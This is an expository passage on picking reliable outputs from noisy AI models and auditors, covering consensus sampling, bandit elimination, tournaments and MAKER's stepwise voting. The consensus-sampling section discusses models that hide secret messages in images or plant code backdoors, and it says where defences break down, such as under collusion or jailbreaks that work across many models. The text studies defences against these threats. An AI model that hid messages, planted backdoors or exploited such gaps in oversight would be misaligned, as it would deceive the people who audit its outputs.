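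When all the medians are within the tolerance ε of the patches' true qualities, the chosen patch is at most 2ε worse than the best one. The best patch's score is at most ε too low, the chosen patch scored at least as high, and its own score is at most ε too high. With ε = 5, a patch of quality 80 could score 75 and lose to a patch of quality 72 that scored 77. If the best patch is more than 10 points better than every other patch, it is always chosen. If two patches differ by less than that, the guarantee doesn't determine which one scores higher, but choosing the worse one loses less than 10 points.

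More scores make a failure less likely, but the guaranteed tolerance stays at 5 points. To shrink the tolerance, the company needs more precise scores, which it can get, for instance, by averaging scores in groups. Halving the tolerance this way requires groups four times as large.

The highest-scoring patch in a poor batch can still be bad, so the selector also needs a minimum score. A company that wants a quality of at least 60 should release a patch only if its median score is 65 or more. It will then sometimes reject patches with a quality between 60 and 70.

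### Answers that have no order

A median is only useful for values that have a meaningful order. Scores of 69, 70 and 71 are all different, but they support one another because they are close together. Three different patches have no meaningful middle. They could be sorted alphabetically, but the median would then depend on spelling unless more than half of the patches were identical, in which case a majority vote would pick the same one.

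*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) applies the median to unordered outputs by sorting the probabilities that several models assign to each output. A language model can usually calculate the probability that it would write a given text by multiplying the probabilities of the text's successive tokens.

Some harm can't be revealed by any inspection, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary picture or a well-concealed vulnerability in code. An auditor that only looks at the output is as likely to accept a picture with a hidden message as a clean one, so its t and f are practically equal and repeating the audit doesn't help. But a model that hides messages assigns its own pictures a much higher probability than ordinary models do.

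In the following example, three models respond to the same request for a patch, and model 3 always inserts a backdoor.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Median | Average of the two smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch D (sound) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Patch E (sound) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Patch F (backdoor) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Picking a model at random would release the backdoor a third of the time. The *pointwise median* takes the middle probability for each output and rescales the results to add up to 1. Patch D then gets a probability of 56%, patch E gets 44%, and the backdoor gets none. Kalai and colleagues prove that if most of the models are safe, the risk of the median distribution is at most the sum of the safe models' risks divided by their *overlap*. The overlap is the lowest probability that any safe model gives to each output, summed over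 all outputs. Here it is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

### Consensus sampling

Nobody knows how to sample efficiently from the pointwise median, because the number of possible outputs is enormous. Kalai and colleagues therefore use a related procedure called *consensus sampling*. The user has k models, assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which, and sets a maximum number of rounds R. Each round has three steps:

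1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to this output.
3. Release the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k.

If R rounds pass without a release, the procedure abstains.

In any one round, the chance of releasing a particular output is the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to it, which can't exceed the average over the s safest models, whichever they are. Over R rounds, the risk of a harmful output is at most R times the average risk of those s models. If each of them would insert a backdoor once in a billion attempts, the limit over ten rounds is one in 100 million, whatever the other models do. Adam Kalai, in a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, points out that the guarantee is of little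 use against failures that are already common. If attackers can trick the safe models 5% of the time, the limit over ten rounds is 50%.

More rounds reduce abstention. In the example with s = 2, each round releases something with probability 0.45, so the procedure abstains 55% of the time after one round and 5% after five. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method achieves a better trade-off between abstention and worst-case risk.

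The practical obstacle is low overlap between safe models. If the two safe models in a group of three overlap by only 0.2, the abstention rate after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Guaranteeing a rate below 5% then takes 29 rounds, which also multiplies the permitted risk by 29. For long texts the overlap can be close to zero, since two harmless models rarely choose the same words throughout. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap for short, constrained outputs such as yes/no decisions or chemical formulas. They also suggest having large models pass short hints to a small trusted model, which would then write the answer.

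The first test of the procedure used artificial data. Three sources produced strings of 64 bits, and one of them hid a secret of up to 16 bits. Consensus sampling suppressed long secrets more strongly than short ones, as expected, since a safe source will often produce a one-bit secret by chance. The second test used images from the model Janus-Pro-7B, which served as two ordinary sources and a third that hid a fictitious credit card number in each picture. Across 30 prompts, consensus sampling never released a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

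Kalai and colleagues call the image test a sanity check. Its conditions were favourable because the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly. With perfect overlap, the theory predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, which are close to the observed rates given only 30 prompts. The experiment therefore does not show how often the procedure would abstain with separately developed models.

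Consensus sampling doesn't require independent errors, as taking the median of one auditor's repeated scores does. It only requires s of the k models to be safe. The other k − s can fail together or even collude, so an attacker would have to plant a backdoor in more than k − s models to defeat the guarantee. The guarantee no longer helps when a failure also affects the models assumed to be safe, as with jailbreak prompts that work on many models at once. If all the models give a harmful answer a similarly high probability, the procedure will readily release it. Models from different developers may well share such weaknesses, just as Iyengar's eight judges often accepted the same wrong answers.

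## Picking one of many outputs: elimination and tournaments

Scoring every candidate to the same precision uses as many calls on weak candidates as on promising ones. A selector can avoid many of those calls by dropping candidates as the evidence against them builds up.

Suppose a model has written 20 patches, only one of which is good, and the auditor has t = 0.6 and f = 0.4. The company runs 20 gambler's ruin walks side by side, one for each patch. Each patch starts with c points instead of zero, drops out if it falls to zero, and wins if it reaches c + u.

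The credit protects the good patch from an unlucky start. The probability that the good patch ever falls 12 points below its starting level is (2/3)^12, or 0.77%, so c = 12 keeps the risk of eliminating it below 1%. With c = 11 the risk would be 1.2%.

The winning margin u has to hold back 19 bad patches, and each of them climbs u points with a probability of about 1/1.5^u. For u = 19 that is 0.045% per patch, or 0.85% for all 19 together. For u = 18 the total would be 1.3%. In general, keeping the total below δ requires

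u ≥ ln((N − 1)/δ)/ln 1.5,

which is where log N comes from. With 2,000 patches instead of 20, u rises only from 19 to 31. The credit stays at 12 however many rivals there are, because the good patch's walk depends only on its own verdicts.

A bad patch loses 0.2 points per call on average, so it runs out of credit after about 60 calls. The good patch needs about 94 calls to win. If every walk runs to its end, the total is about 1,230 calls. A fixed vote with the same guarantees would need roughly 190 calls per patch, or 3,800 in all. If none of the 20 patches is good, they almost always all drop out and the company abstains, with about a 0.9% chance that it releases a bad patch.

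The company can also run the walks one after another and stop at the first winner. It then tests only half of the bad patches on average and uses about 660 calls. If ten of the 20 patches are good, it needs only about 150 calls. Running the walks in parallel uses more calls but takes less time, because all the calls in a round can happen at once.

### Successive elimination

A company that knows too little about t and f to set up a walk can still compare the patches' acceptance rates. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006) study this problem in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit*, using slot machines with unknown payout rates. Here, each patch is a machine, an audit is one pull of its arm, and an acceptance is a payout.

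In their *successive elimination*, each round has three steps:

1. Audit every remaining candidate once.
2. Calculate the share of its audits that each candidate has passed so far.
3. Drop every candidate whose share is at least 2α below the highest share.

The rounds continue until one candidate is left. The confidence width α shrinks as the audits accumulate. With n candidates at the start, k completed rounds and a permitted failure probability of δ, it is

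α = √(ln(5nk²/δ)/k),

where the 5 could be any constant above 4.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a given candidate's share differs from its true acceptance rate by α or more in round k is at most 2δ/(5nk²). Summed over all candidates and rounds, these probabilities total at most about 0.66δ, because the sum of 1/k² is π²/6. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every share stays within α of the candidate's true rate in every round. In that case, the best candidate is never eliminated, because its share is less than α too low and any rival's is less than α too high, so no rival can lead it by 2α. A candidate whose true rate is Δ below the best is likewise sure to be eliminated by the time α has shrunk to Δ/4.

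Since α shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds, a candidate with gap Δ is eliminated after a number of rounds roughly proportional to 1/Δ². The total number of audits is, up to a constant factor, the sum of ln(n/(δΔ))/Δ² over all candidates except the best.

Suppose five patches have acceptance rates of 0.90, 0.85, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. The inverse squared gaps between the best patch and the others are 400, 6.3, 2.8 and 1.6, and the best patch needs as many audits as the runner-up. Ignoring logarithms, the total is about 811 units, of which 800 go to separating the top two. Auditing all five patches as long as the top two would take 2,000 units.

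Without prior knowledge, elimination needs many more calls when all the gaps are alike. With one patch at 0.6, 19 at 0.4 and δ = 1%, α is still 0.43 after 100 rounds, so no patch can be dropped unless two shares differ by 0.86. Elimination typically drops the bad patches after about 2,500 rounds, or 50,000 calls, compared with 1,230 calls for the walks. The width α is larger than Hoeffding's inequality requires, but the narrowest width that the same proof allows would only halve the number of calls.

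A more basic problem is that the procedure may never end if several outputs are good. In the running example, all good patches have the same acceptance rate, so the gap between any two of them is zero. Even-Dar and colleagues offer a version that only has to find a candidate whose acceptance rate is within ε of the best. It stops once each of the m survivors has had a number of audits proportional to ln(m/δ)/ε², and returns the leader.

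### Dropping half at a time

*Median elimination*, from the same paper, aims to find a candidate within ε of the best. In each round the company audits all remaining candidates equally often and drops those that score below the median. The best candidate only has to reach the median to survive a round, so it is dropped only if its own score was too low or many worse candidates were overrated at the same time. If it is dropped, a candidate nearly as good will probably survive.

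Each round halves the number of candidates and multiplies the audits per candidate by 16/9, apart from a slowly growing logarithm. The total number of audits per round therefore shrinks by about a ninth, and the sum over all rounds stays proportional to (n/ε²) ln(1/δ). Auditing every candidate equally would require an extra factor of ln n. In the worst case, no method can improve on the elimination total by more than a constant factor.

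But median elimination has very large constants. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 1%, its first round alone takes 41,000 audits for each of 20 patches, while the whole equal plan needs about 1,700 for each. At these settings the equal plan needs fewer audits for any number of candidates below 10^86. *An Optimal Elimination Algorithm for Learning a Best Arm* (2020) describes an elimination rule that needs over 6,000 times fewer samples than median elimination when there are many candidates. Median elimination is still useful in proofs. *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification* (2026), for example, uses a version of it as a subroutine whose number of samples is known in advance.

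A company with a fixed budget can use a simpler form of halving. *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms* (2026) describes two fixed-budget methods. Successive Rejects drops the candidate with the lowest average after each phase, and Sequential Halving drops roughly the lower half. With either method, the probability of error falls exponentially as the budget grows. Suppose a company has one good patch and seven bad ones, and splits 1,200 calls equally among three rounds of halving. Each patch gets 50 audits in the first round, the four survivors get 100 more each, and the last two get 200 more each. With the running example's rates, the company loses the good patch about once in 200 attempts, nearly always in the first round.

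### The best output or any good one

The company in the running example only needs a patch that works. Finding one is cheaper than finding the best for two reasons.

One is that the difficulty no longer depends on how close the top candidates are to each other. In the example with five patches, suppose the company would accept any patch with a rate above 0.65. The top two patches are 0.25 and 0.20 above that threshold, so the inverse squared gaps are 16 and 25 instead of 400. *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback* (2017) defines the task with a fixed threshold like this one, and notes that finding a given number of good candidates is a weaker requirement than finding all of them. *lil'HDoC* (Tsai et al., 2024) gives a bound for finding the first λ good candidates out of K. In its formula, the factor ln(1/δ), which grows as the allowed error probability δ shrinks, applies only to those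 λ candidates. The terms for the other K − λ contain only the logarithm of that factor, since the procedure doesn't have to prove that they are bad.

The other reason is that the company can ignore most of the pool when good outputs are common. If one patch in ten is good, a random sample of 44 has a 99% chance of containing at least one good patch, whether the pool holds 800 patches or 80,000. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (2019) uses random subsets of different sizes. A larger subset can be worth the extra auditing because it is more likely to include a candidate that is easy to recognise as good.

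### The knockout tournament

An auditor can also compare two candidates and say which is better. *Simple and Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, first posted in November 2024) describes a selector built from such comparisons. A language model writes N solutions to a problem, and the procedure pairs them at random. The model compares each pair K times, and the solution that wins the majority advances, with ties broken at random. This repeats until one solution is left. The whole procedure takes at most (K + 1)N model calls, including those that write the solutions.

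The guarantee rests on two assumptions about the problem at hand. The model must write a correct solution with some probability p_gen above zero. And for every pair of one correct and one incorrect solution, each comparison must favour the correct one with probability of at least p_comp, which is above one half. Repeated comparisons also have to be independent. Then

P(failure) ≤ (1 − p_gen)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ · e^(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²).

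The first term is the probability that no solution is correct. For the second, the proof follows one correct solution through the bracket, switching to the winner if it loses to another correct solution. This path has at most ⌈log₂ N⌉ matches, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of losing each one to an incorrect solution. Matches between two incorrect solutions don't matter.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the failure rate goes to zero as N grows with K fixed. If p is the share of correct solutions in one round and q is the probability that a match of K comparisons picks the correct solution, the share in the next round is at least p + (2q − 1)(p − p²). The table applies both results to 64 solutions with p_gen = 0.1 and p_comp = 0.6, assuming that no comparison is more accurate than 0.6.

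| Comparisons per match (K) | Total calls | Chance of a correct winner | Minimum guaranteed by the failure bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 26% | none |
| 15 | 1,009 | 73% | none |
| 101 | 6,427 | 99.5% | 20% |
| 327 | 20,665 | 99.9% | 99% |

The bound is very pessimistic, partly because it tracks only one correct solution when there are usually several. But increasing N alone is a poor strategy with a weak comparer. With K = 1, reaching 99% would take 33 rounds, which requires more than eight billion solutions.

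For an auditor with t = 0.6 and f = 0.4, testing solutions one at a time would take far fewer calls than the tournament with K = 101 and be at least as reliable. The company would reject nine bad solutions on average before finding a good one, which takes about 650 audits. A tournament of 64 reaches 99.5% reliability with so few calls only if comparisons are right about 80% of the time, in which case K = 9 is enough.

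The experiments used models that are now long outdated. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, a mixture of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B improved from 45% to 55% as N rose to 64. The reasoning model QwQ-32B improved from 60% to 72% on a harder subset with N = 16. With the mixture, a tournament of eight solutions, which uses at most 40 calls, did better than a majority vote over 64 solutions. Chen and colleagues then picked out the problems on which the model sometimes wrote a correct solution and usually recognised it. In fresh runs on those problems, the mixture gained about 25 points. A company couldn't pick out such problems in practice, because doing so requires the answer key.

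Increasing K improved accuracy much less than the theory suggests. It stopped helping at K = 2 for a single model, enough to show each pair in both orders, and at K = 4 for the mixture, enough to do so with both models. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the low sampling temperature of 0.1 used for comparisons. At that setting the model mostly repeats its first answer, so further comparisons add little evidence. The gains came almost entirely from having more solutions to choose from and from using a second model.

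The requirement that every correct solution beats every incorrect one is strict. A *league*, the paper's other selector, compares each solution with several random opponents and picks the solution with the highest average win rate. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a correct solution A loses to an incorrect solution B 60% of the time, but beats another incorrect solution C, the most common one, 90% of the time. B and C are evenly matched. A's average win rate is 0.72 and B's is 0.52, so the league picks A even though A usually loses to B.

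The reverse can also happen. If A beats both rivals 60% of the time but B beats C, which is common, 90% of the time, B's average is 0.72 and A's is 0.58. The league then wrongly picks B, while a knockout with enough comparisons per match picks A. In the experiments, the two selectors performed about equally well, and four or five opponents per solution were enough in a league of 16.

### Surviving a loss

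In a knockout, a single lost match can eliminate even the best candidate. *When Majority Voting Fails* (Sun and Dance, 2012) describes an older scheme that allows several losses. It was designed for paid online workers, who were better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. A worker picks the better of two answers drawn from the pool, and the other gets a loss. An answer leaves the pool after T losses. For m answers, this takes fewer than (m + 2)T comparisons.

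They tested it on a Chinese idiom about trying something beyond one's ability and failing. Of 30 workers who translated it, 70% gave the literal version, "Like a dog fails to draw a tiger", so a majority vote picked the wrong answer. With six different translations in the pool and T = 16, only the correct one was left after 91 matches. The other five had lost 16 matches each, so the winner had lost 11.

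The probability of eliminating the best answer is at most m·e^(−δ²T/4). Here δ measures how much more often a rival loses than the best answer does, counting only matches in which at least one of them loses. For the idiom test, the bound is above 10% even with δ = 1, the largest possible value. With δ = 0.2, guaranteeing an error probability below 1% takes T = 640, which could require 5,000 comparisons for six answers. In simulations based on the workers' choices, loss counting still made fewer errors than using the same number of two-way comparisons to compare every pair equally often.

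More comparisons help only if the workers tend to prefer the right answer. If they favour a wrong one, more comparisons make it more likely to win. Sun and Dance ran twelve experiments, in which workers chose among two, three or four answers for the idiom and three puzzles. By their estimates, the workers favoured the correct answer in only five. On a puzzle about how long two chickens take to lay 32 eggs, the workers favoured a wrong answer whether they had two, three or four choices.

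A candidate's earlier wins can also count in its favor. Chen and Frazier (2017), in *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, describe Winner Stays, a method designed for recommending products. It scores each item by its wins minus losses and keeps comparing the leader with one challenger at a time. A challenger drops out once its score falls one point below where it started, but the leader drops out only after losing its whole accumulated lead. If the better item wins each comparison with probability at least 0.6, a good leader needs about five comparisons per challenger, and the probability that a worse item leads at any point from the twelfth pass through the list onward is at most (2/3)^12, or 0.77%.

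Winner Stays avoids a weakness of knockouts in which each match is a gambler's ruin walk. Two equally bad patches are equally likely to win each comparison, so a walk with limits at ±16 takes 256 calls on average to choose between them, compared with 80 when one patch is good. In a bracket of 20 patches with one good one, most matches are between two bad patches and don't help find the good one. In Winner Stays, bad patches no longer meet each other once a good patch leads.

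### Verdicts or comparisons

The company can turn any auditor with t above f into a comparer by auditing both patches separately, preferring the one that passes, and flipping a coin if the verdicts agree. This picks the good patch with probability (1 + t − f)/2, and the company doesn't need to know t or f. The auditor with t = 0.7 and f = 0.6, for which the plain walk failed, becomes a comparer that is right 55% of the time. Asking directly which patch is better takes one call instead of two, so it is worthwhile if the answer is right about as often as this or more often.

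*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested separate scoring and direct comparison with the same judge, GPT-5. When the judge scored responses separately from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different values. Across 7,000 pairs of responses, 59.8% had tied scores, while only 3.9% tied when compared directly. Choosing by score achieved 21.1% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over random choice, and choosing by direct comparison achieved 61.2%. In 3,662 pairs, the scores were tied although the reference labels differed. When asked to compare these pairs directly, the judge preferred one response in nearly all of them and was right 78.5% of the time. The temperature was zero, so scoring the same responses again would probably have broken few of the ties.

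These figures make comparisons look somewhat better than they are. The sample included 500 pairs in which one response was deliberately bad, and Landesberg found that the gains from comparisons were less consistent when choosing among four responses on a limited budget. Separate scoring also gets harder with more candidates. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judge scores were less reliable for picking a research agent's verified run over four to seven flawed alternatives than over just one. The verified run has to outscore every alternative to be chosen.

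A judge can look reliable on average and still choose badly. Landesberg's judge had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all prompts, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Most of the agreement was about which prompts tend to get good responses, which doesn't help a selector choose among responses to one prompt. Comparing two candidates removes any error that affects both equally.

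Comparisons introduce their own errors, such as a preference for whichever response comes first. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, ask every question with the responses in both orders and choose at random if the two answers conflict. In their knockout, several model judges each compare two solutions on one aspect, such as logical soundness, and the majority decides the match. The judge model was Gemini 2.5 Flash when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the solutions, and GPT-5 mini when GPT-5.2 or Qwen3-8B did. With eight solutions per problem, the tournament came first in 14 of 15 combinations of task and writing model. It did better than having judges of the same aspects approve each solution separately, which supports comparing solutions. It also did better than a knockout with one general judge on a matched budget, which suggests that asking different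 questions is more useful than repeating one.

A tournament always has a winner, so it can't abstain. A company that uses comparisons should therefore test the winner separately before releasing it. In the running example, testing the winner with a walk with limits at ±12 adds about 59 calls, far fewer than running a walk for each of the 20 patches. The test needs fewer calls if the tournament has already raised the odds that its winner is good.

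### Candidates that change during testing

All of these methods assume that a candidate's quality stays the same while the company tests it. This is true of a finished patch, but not of a strategy against an opponent that learns. In *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, Lyu and Xu (2026) consider a player who tries out strategies in practice games and then either commits to one for the next game or abstains. They describe red-teaming of language models (searching for inputs that make a model misbehave) as a related case, because developers can repair the failures testers find.

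Ordinary sequential tests fail in this setting because the last observation always comes before the game that counts. If the player commits as soon as the results reach some threshold, an opponent that sees the same results knows when this happens and can fix its weakness just before the next game. Playing another practice game to check would give the opponent another chance to adapt.

Lyu and Xu prove that no stopping rule based only on the results can work. If such a rule commits to a bad strategy with probability at most ε against every opponent, it also commits to a good strategy with probability at most ε, even when the opponent never adapts. The timing must therefore depend on something the opponent can't see. The chance of committing after any given game must also be at most ε, since the opponent could have chosen that moment to adapt.

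Their rule, called SPAR, first draws a secret number between 0 and 1. It then updates a likelihood ratio after each game, as in Wald's test, but with a cap. When a win would push the ratio above the cap, the excess goes into a separate total. The player commits once this total reaches the secret number. The cap is low enough that one game adds at most ε to the total, so the chance of committing at any given moment is at most ε. After the strategy falls below the required win probability, the total grows by at most ε on average from then on, which limits the chance of a wrong commitment to ε. This last bound assumes that a strategy the opponent has learned to beat doesn't recover while the player keeps using it.

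This protection requires many more games than an ordinary test. If the probability of committing at any one moment can't exceed ε, the player needs at least (1 − ε)/ε possible moments to commit to a good strategy with probability 1 − ε, or 99 moments for ε = 1%. For a strategy whose win probability is Δ above the target q, the number of games is proportional to q(1 − q)/(εΔ²). An ordinary test has ln(1/ε) in place of the 1/ε. Cutting the permitted error from 5% to 1% therefore takes five times as many games, compared with about one and a half times as many for an ordinary test. The strategy's advantage also has to last that long, and no rule can reduce either requirement by more than a constant factor.

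When there are several strategies, Lyu and Xu screen each one in blocks of games that double in length, then run SPAR only on the first to pass. As with the parallel walks, the company has to reach high confidence in only one candidate.

They compared the whole procedure with an ordinary likelihood-ratio test in simulations with a target win probability of 0.60 and a permitted error of 5%. In one simulation, a good strategy's win probability dropped from 0.65 to 0.62 after 100 wins and to 0.50 after 100,000. SPAR chose correctly in 97.1% of runs and the ordinary test in 53.3%. Much of this difference may come from how the ordinary test was set up rather than from the opponent's timing. The test was set to detect a win probability of 0.65, so at 0.62 its evidence drifts downward even though the strategy still meets the target.

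Lyu and Xu also replayed rock-paper-scissors games against a bot that learns a player's habits, continuing from 21 recorded matches. With a target of 0.55 and 80 more rounds, 8.8% of replays ended with the procedure committing to a strategy that still met the target, compared with 4.8% for the ordinary test. With 200 rounds, the procedure's success rate fell to 1.6%, and the ordinary test always abstained. The larger budget lengthened the first screen from two rounds to 32, which gave the bot more time to learn.

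## A million-step puzzle solved by voting

The selectors described so far choose one output for one task. A long task needs a correct output at every step, so a small chance of error per step becomes a large chance of failure overall. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that ran a gambler's ruin race at each step of a puzzle and completed all 1,048,575 steps without a mistake. Most of the researchers work at the AI lab of the IT company Cognizant.

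The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first peg. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, and the 20 disks that MAKER moved take 1,048,575.

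A model that gets each move right 99% of the time makes its first error after about 100 moves on average. Its chance of solving 20 disks without an error is 0.99^1,048,575, or about one in 10^4577. When researchers at Apple asked leading models in 2025 to write out the whole solution, success rates fell sharply after five or six disks. According to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the models failed completely beyond about eight. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports the same collapse on a version with randomly labelled disks, and finds that an accumulation of small random errors fits the data. Voting may therefore help, because repetition can remove random errors.

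### One step per call

In MAKER, each model call makes a single move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy with two cases:

- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

The model outputs its move and the resulting position, which goes into the prompt for the next step. The prompt leaves out the earlier moves, so a long history can't confuse the model.

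Short steps also make voting practical. If each call made 1,000 moves and the model got each one right 99% of the time, only about one response in 23,000 would be completely correct. Nearly all the others would contain different mistakes, so they would rarely match one another. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the whole task would take about 23,000 times as many tokens as with one move per call.

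### A race between answers

At each step, MAKER samples answers until one has k more votes than any other. Two responses count as votes for the same answer if both the move and the resulting position match exactly. MAKER has no separate auditor, but a new answer that matches an earlier one is evidence for it, much like an auditor's acceptance. In the earlier software bug example, a new patch gave no information about the patches already written.

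Suppose only two answers appear, the correct one with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p. The difference between their vote counts is then a gambler's ruin walk that stops at ±k, and the wrong answer wins with probability 1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))^k), as for repeated verdicts. With several wrong answers, there is no known closed formula. Meyerson and colleagues therefore assume the worst case, in which all the wrong answers are identical. Different wrong answers would split the wrong votes, making the correct answer more likely to win.

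If every step has the same p, the chance of a perfect run over s steps is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, a wrong answer wins about one step in 970,000. The puzzle has slightly more steps than that, so the chance of a perfect run is 34%. With k = 4, a wrong answer wins one step in 96 million, and the chance of a perfect run rises to 99%. The larger lead increases the average number of calls per step only from 3.1 to 4.1.

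The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps because each vote added to the lead makes errors rarer by a constant factor, p/(1 − p). For p = 0.99 this factor is 99, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger to be equally reliable. In the legend behind the puzzle, monks are moving 64 disks, which takes about 18 billion billion moves. With p = 0.99 at every step and independent errors, a lead of 11 votes would give a 99.8% chance of a perfect run.

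Accuracy per call matters much more. The table shows the smallest lead that gives at least a 95% chance of a perfect run with 20 disks.

| Accuracy per call | Lead k | Average calls per step | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 | 3.2 million |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 | 4.3 million |
| 90% | 8 | 10 | 10.5 million |
| 60% | 42 | 210 | 220 million |

### The run

Meyerson and colleagues first measured several models' error rates on samples of steps, then used those rates to estimate how much each model would cost to run for a 95% chance of success. The error rates stayed stable as the number of disks grew. Among OpenAI's models, gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token and o3-mini made the fewest errors, but gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, had by far the lowest expected cost. It saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. The open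 model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper still, but its provider's service was less reliable.

For gpt-4.1-mini, the formula gave k = 3, which implies a measured error rate below about 0.36% per call. The run therefore took more than three million calls. The shortest responses in the first round of voting were 256 tokens long, so the total output was probably at least 800 million tokens.

MAKER got every step right. Almost all the calls went into the first three votes, after which the number of undecided steps fell exponentially. The run would also have been perfect under a weaker rule that accepts the first answer to get three votes. But this was a single run, so it can't confirm that the chance of success was as high as the formula predicts.

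### Errors that recur

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that all steps are equally hard. To check for recurring errors, Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 randomly sampled steps. No step went wrong both times, so most errors clearly came from random variation between calls. But a sample of this size can easily miss a few very hard steps, and one step that the model always fails is enough to ruin the run. If there were 50 such steps among the million, the sample would include none of them 62% of the time.

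The full run contained some unusually hard steps. If the model had made errors on 0.2% of calls at every step, the chance of any step needing more than nine votes would have been about 0.1%, but step 10,241 needed 18. The correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. Some responses mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. They wrote the resulting position in two ways, one with disk 13 at the bottom of the peg and one with it at the top. Exact matching counted these as different answers, which split the wrong votes and made it easier for the correct answer to pull ahead. Meyerson and colleagues drew more votes after the decision and found that the correct answer's lead kept growing.

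MAKER also discards responses that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, and samples again. In the first tests, a program repaired common formatting errors instead, but bad formatting often accompanied confused reasoning. In one long response, the model misjudged which disks were free to move and found three legal moves where the strategy allows only one. It kept repeating its reasoning until it hit a limit of 2,048 tokens.

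About 10% of responses longer than 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly one in 1,000 shorter ones. Long responses were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the overall error rate. Discarding them helped by reducing recurring errors, which Meyerson and colleagues measured by counting the steps whose first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would produce at most one or two such steps in the whole puzzle. There were many more when long responses were allowed and a program repaired the formatting. Discarding long or badly formatted responses removed some of these steps, but it can't remove wrong answers that are short and well formatted.

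### How far the result carries

The puzzle suited this method well. The prompt supplied the strategy, each step applied one simple rule, and there was only one right answer, which a program could match exactly. Cognizant describes the achievement as flawlessly executing a known plan.

The method also needs the right answer to be the most common one at every step. Suppose that at one step, a particular wrong answer comes up 60% of the time and the right one 40%. The right answer then wins that step 23% of the time with k = 3, and 1% with k = 11.

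Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n coloured checkers have to swap places along a row. They also supplied the strategy, made one move per call and required a lead of three votes. GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in 20% of runs with n = 13, 100% with n = 14, none with n = 15, 96% with n = 16 and none with n = 17. Success depended on whether a puzzle contained steps that the model usually gets wrong, not on its length, and even the longest of these puzzles takes only 323 moves. With n = 15, GPT-5.2 was wrong more than half the time on its hardest steps, although it made almost no errors on most of the others.

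Most of the mistakes came from miscounting a long row of identical checkers when writing out the new position. In the Towers of Hanoi, each disk has its own number, which makes positions easier to copy. With up to 12 disks, the model o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every step of that puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help, but did not test this.

For n = 17, Pushkin and Abbé planned to accept a move if all 17 samples agreed on it, but GPT-5.2's samples agreed on wrong moves so often that this would have ruined almost every run. They drew 70 samples instead. When samples disagreed, their system had the model predict eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the previous one, and voted among the predictions for the current move. This raised o4-mini's success rate with n = 13 from zero to 76%, but used almost five times as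 many tokens as ordinary voting. The model could often get a hard step right when it started from an earlier position. They did not test MAKER's rule for discarding responses, and doubt that it would catch errors the model makes confidently.

An obvious objection to MAKER is that a short program solves the Towers of Hanoi perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, but they use the puzzle to measure how many steps a system built from language models can carry out. One could also object that real tasks usually tolerate a few errors. The researchers reply that allowing no errors exposes problems that would otherwise go unnoticed, and that some safety-critical systems can't tolerate any.

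The first reply is a fair defence of the experiment, but it doesn't show that the method would work where programs can't. The puzzle is easy to program because each step follows a known rule and has one right answer, and voting works for the same reason. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues let the model decide how to split up each problem and used further calls to vote on the proposals. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. The steps didn't have to be supplied in advance, but multiplication still has a single right answer that is easy to match.

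### Voting with a limited budget

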